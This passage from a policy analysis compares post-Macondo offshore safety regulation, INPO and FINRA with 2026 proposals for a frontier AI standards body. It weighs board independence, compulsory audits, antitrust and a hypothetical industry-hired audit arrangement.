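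Most of the enforcement visible to outsiders has concerned paperwork. BSEE cited seven operators for not completing their audits on time, in addition to the five it ordered to halt operations in November 2013. Its 2019 enforcement policy called for limited use of formal violation notices, and the cases it listed were mainly failures to submit required documents. In 2024 BSEE proposed telling companies' leaders that they could face enforcement if they ignored its warnings about deficiencies. Congress has given BSEE more money, including enough to nearly double its inspectors in the Gulf, but in 2023 the National Academies found that the agency had not yet built up its own team of accredited auditors.

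On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging BSEE with the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which leases offshore areas to oil companies and reviews the environmental effects. The new agency is called the Marine Minerals Administration. The government had separated safety regulation from leasing after Macondo so that officials responsible for safety would not also be responsible for promoting development.

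The Department of the Interior argued in *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* that having two bureaus duplicated management, computer systems and support staff. It said a single agency could use its experts more flexibly and consider safety at every stage, from leasing to the removal of old platforms. The merger would also help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, according to the department. It said the main causes of the disaster had been failures by companies, not the structure of the old regulator, and that a separate office would continue to collect the revenue.

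*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that Democrats and environmentalists saw the order as a reversal of key reforms. When the department announced its plan in April, the environmental group NRDC objected that the post-Macondo investigation had found dangerous conflicts of interest in having one agency handle both leasing and safety. A document published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee raised "serious concerns" that the department was "collapsing the firewall" between the two functions.

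The evidence does not settle the argument. As of 2023, the National Academies had seen no compelling evidence that BSEE or its predecessor, MMS, had acted improperly in overseeing the industry. Even if MMS did nothing improper, it was too accommodating when it let API delay compulsory safety systems for years. The department's account of the disaster also leaves out the lack of meaningful federal rules on cementing and pressure tests.

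The order keeps all existing regulations in force, including the requirement for outside audits, so the new agency takes over supervising the Center. The agency's director has nine months to finalise its structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, and must report on the inspection programme within a year.

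## What the case suggests for an INPO-style body for AI companies

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a safety body that looked more like the Center than like INPO. They hoped to launch it, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. "Frontier" models are the most capable AI systems, which only a few companies can afford to build. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that SAFA would write standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. The companies had not said how SAFA would enforce these standards.

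### How the companies arrived at this plan

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, where industry consortia have helped make people safer. It argues that voluntary initiatives could help govern AI too, because the companies have the expertise and money. Most of its recommendations are for consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum.

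Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum. By April 2026 every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). The Forum coordinates its members' work on managing risk. But membership is voluntary, no government agency supervises the Forum, and it has no legal power to fine a company or block a model.

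Thomas wanted Congress to turn the Forum into something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Every US brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, which writes rules, examines its members and can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

Google adopted the FINRA structure in a policy paper in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body under federal supervision (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026). Under Hassabis's plan, independent technical experts would review models and the industry would supply the money and computing power, according to 杨's *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering its own version,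 which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop and which would have answered to the SEC.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred an approach based on the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, the government would require technical tests and audits, and would block or reverse the release of an AI model that failed. But Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

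The federal plan then stalled because a draft executive order lacked support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed it publicly, according to another Chinese account, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies still cited FINRA as their model, but the plan no longer included an agency to supervise the body, and they had not decided who would have to join.

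Neither of Thomas's articles mentions the Center, so its lessons for AI are inferences from the offshore record. People could reasonably draw three different lessons from that record.

### Keep the body away from the lobby

The Commission concluded that one organisation cannot both look for its members' weaknesses and defend their reputation. The offshore record partly supports this, since API resisted compulsory safety systems for years.

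The episode most relevant to AI came in 1993, when API published RP 75 and the regulator promised two years without new rules. The voluntary standard had become a reason to delay compulsory rules. AI companies could use a standards body in the same way. OpenAI's policy framework of June 2026 would have federal law override state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified this part "far more fully" than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors on which everything else depended. SAFA might therefore strengthen the case for overriding state laws before it had checked any models. 李 reported a related complaint from one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations to answer public worry.

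Keeping SAFA out of a trade association would be easy, but its founders would still have their own interests in Washington, so who sits on its board matters more. In April Thomas proposed a seat for every member company, alongside independent directors. By July Thomas wanted members to elect a smaller group of industry directors, with independent directors in the majority, as at FINRA, where they outnumber industry directors 12 to 10.

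This goes further than INPO, whose board still consists of utility chief executives. Industry control did not make INPO lenient, so independence from the industry is not always essential. Separation is worth having because it makes a body's findings more believable, but leaving API would not have given the Center the power to grade operators or make them join, which were its largest gaps.

### Make it compulsory

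The offshore case also supports the view that the law matters more than who owns the body. Most operators stayed outside the Center, which reached the whole industry only through the audits that BSEE made compulsory.

Every US utility with a nuclear plant is still a member of INPO, and the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called its methods "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). The start-ups now developing new kinds of reactor have been slower to sign up. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for such reactors, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that these companies would question any cost that did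 not directly help them make money.

This shows that although every utility belongs to INPO, firms that did not go through Three Mile Island do not automatically join. It is not yet a mass refusal, since few of the newcomers have built a reactor, Oklo hoped to join within the year, and INPO had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven companies beyond the 11 already in the supplier programme.

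INPO has more influence over new companies where federal rules support it. It accredits the training programmes that the NRC requires of any company that licenses a reactor under either of the agency's two established sets of rules. INPO executive Jeff Place said in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that INPO was already adjusting the accreditation process with new companies.

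Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about AI in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, after studying seven US compliance regimes and interviewing experts. They rated an industry-led certification scheme medium-low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that companies would comply, and rated government-enforced standards high on both. These ratings are judgements rather than measured results, and they cover only the protection of models from theft and misuse, which is one part of AI safety. Mitch and colleagues also thought that companies might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped to write them.

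SAFA would start with a gap of this kind. According to 李, its planners did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) saw a narrow role for self-regulators but did not think they should replace public oversight.

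A compulsory scheme needs a regulator that can act on what auditors find. In the summer of 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. According to Thomas, informal negotiations ended both restrictions. So the US government can stop a model, but it has no regular procedure for deciding when to. The EU has such a procedure under its AI Act, which since August 2026 has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. But Thomas points out that the Act leaves technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants. California also has a frontier AI law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way the state implements it to affect regulation elsewhere.

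The law would also have to deal with antitrust. Rival companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking competition law, even if their reason is safety. FINRA can set common rules for more than 3,000 competing firms because Congress wrote the arrangement into statute. Senators have sought to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. The answer probably depends on what the body does. Certifying auditors seems much less risky than deciding when competitors may release their models.

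Compulsory audits have limits too. Four rounds of them did not reduce deficiencies in the five parts of SEMS where offshore operators had the most trouble. A law requiring every AI company to hire an auditor could not ensure that the audits were good.

### INPO may be a special case

The most pessimistic lesson is that INPO worked because of conditions that few industries share. Its members competed little, had no secrets to protect and shared the cost of accidents. If these conditions were decisive, the Center would have been weaker than INPO wherever the industry had put it. INPO's difficulty with start-ups also fits this explanation, because those companies compete and guard their designs. Place said INPO was drawing up non-disclosure agreements with some of them just to be able to talk to them.

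AI companies are much more like the start-ups than the utilities. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped a safety commitment on new models, saying that it made little sense to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead". AI companies' training data and methods are trade secrets, so an inspector on loan from a rival would be a serious problem. Thomas would have permanent staff do the examinations and use borrowed employees only to help draft rules. This is sensible but expensive. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, so a hundred of them would cost as much as all of INPO did in 2011.

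The small number of AI companies is an advantage. A self-regulator might have a dozen members, fewer than INPO's 26 utilities, so their chief executives could easily meet to hear one another's grades. Rivalry might also help, since Thomas expects members to want their competitors inspected. It is harder to decide when new entrants should join. Thomas suggests that membership should start with any company whose model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, and that the government should control the threshold so that incumbents can't set it to suit themselves. Some in the industry fear that SAFA's standards would shut out competitors, especially developers of open models, but Thomas thinks compliance would cost little compared with the billions that frontier developers spend on computing.

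AI auditors would also lack a settled standard to audit against. INPO could count emergency shutdowns and measure workers' exposure to radiation, and offshore auditors at least had RP 75. Most of the measurements and thresholds that OpenAI's framework relies on did not exist in June 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Until they do, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety policy but will struggle to judge whether the policy was good enough.

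Insurance is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner. Cyber insurers struggled for decades because the data they needed were secret, hard to interpret and soon out of date. They eventually reduced some risks by insisting on basic precautions such as prompt software updates, but judging a frontier model is much harder.

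It is also unclear whether trouble at one AI company hurts the others. The government's restrictions on Anthropic and then OpenAI suggest that trouble can spread, but a company may also win customers when a rival has to withdraw a model. Nobody could gain that way from the 2010 moratorium in the Gulf.

FINRA is the best reason to think self-regulation can work without INPO's advantages. Its members compete fiercely, and it governs them through binding rules rather than loyalty to one another. It has also failed badly at times, as when it missed Bernie Madoff's fraud. The AI industry's lack of INPO's advantages is therefore mainly a reason not to rely on peer pressure, and it strengthens the case for compulsion.

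### An example: auditors whom the AI companies hire

Suppose five AI companies set up a trade body in 2027. It lobbies for them and accredits three audit firms. No law requires an audit, but the members promise to have one before each major release.

One member hires an accredited firm to examine its next model. The auditors check the company's conduct against its published safety policy and find two problems. Staff tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but did not repeat the test after further training. Employees also began using the model three weeks before the company's safety review. The firm gives its report to the company, which promises to do better next time and releases the model on schedule.

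The trade body can withdraw the audit firm's accreditation if the audit was careless, but it can't delay the model's release. The other four companies never hear about the missed test, although they may be making the same mistake. If the audited company dislikes the report, it can hire one of the other two audit firms next year.

Measured against the Commission's conditions, the arrangement does badly:

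| Condition | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from any trade or advocacy group | Fails | The same body lobbies for its members |
| Chief executives create and fund it, with rewards and sanctions | Partly meets | The companies pay, but the body can punish only audit firms |
| Its own staff and borrowed experts audit, and assess safety culture | Fails | Each company hires an outside firm, which checks its written policy |
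| It shares lessons and looks for trends | Fails | The report stays with the company |
| It holds members to the world's best standards and binds contractors | Fails | The auditors use the company's own policy, and contractors make no promise |
| An outsider audits the body after five years | Could meet | The members would only have to arrange it |
| A strong regulator works alongside it | Fails in the US | No agency receives the report or checks the corrections |

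The example is weaker than the offshore system, in which operators must send their audit reports and correction plans to the regulator. Congress could remove much of that difference by requiring companies to undergo the audits and send the results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests some frontier models.

SAFA could also turn out better than this imaginary body. In September its planners were still debating whether it should test models itself, because some doubted that CAISI had the resources to do enough, 李 reported. Doing its own testing would bring SAFA closer to INPO than the Center has ever been. But unless Congress gave it more power, keeping a dangerous model off the market would still take a government order, as closing Peach Bottom did.
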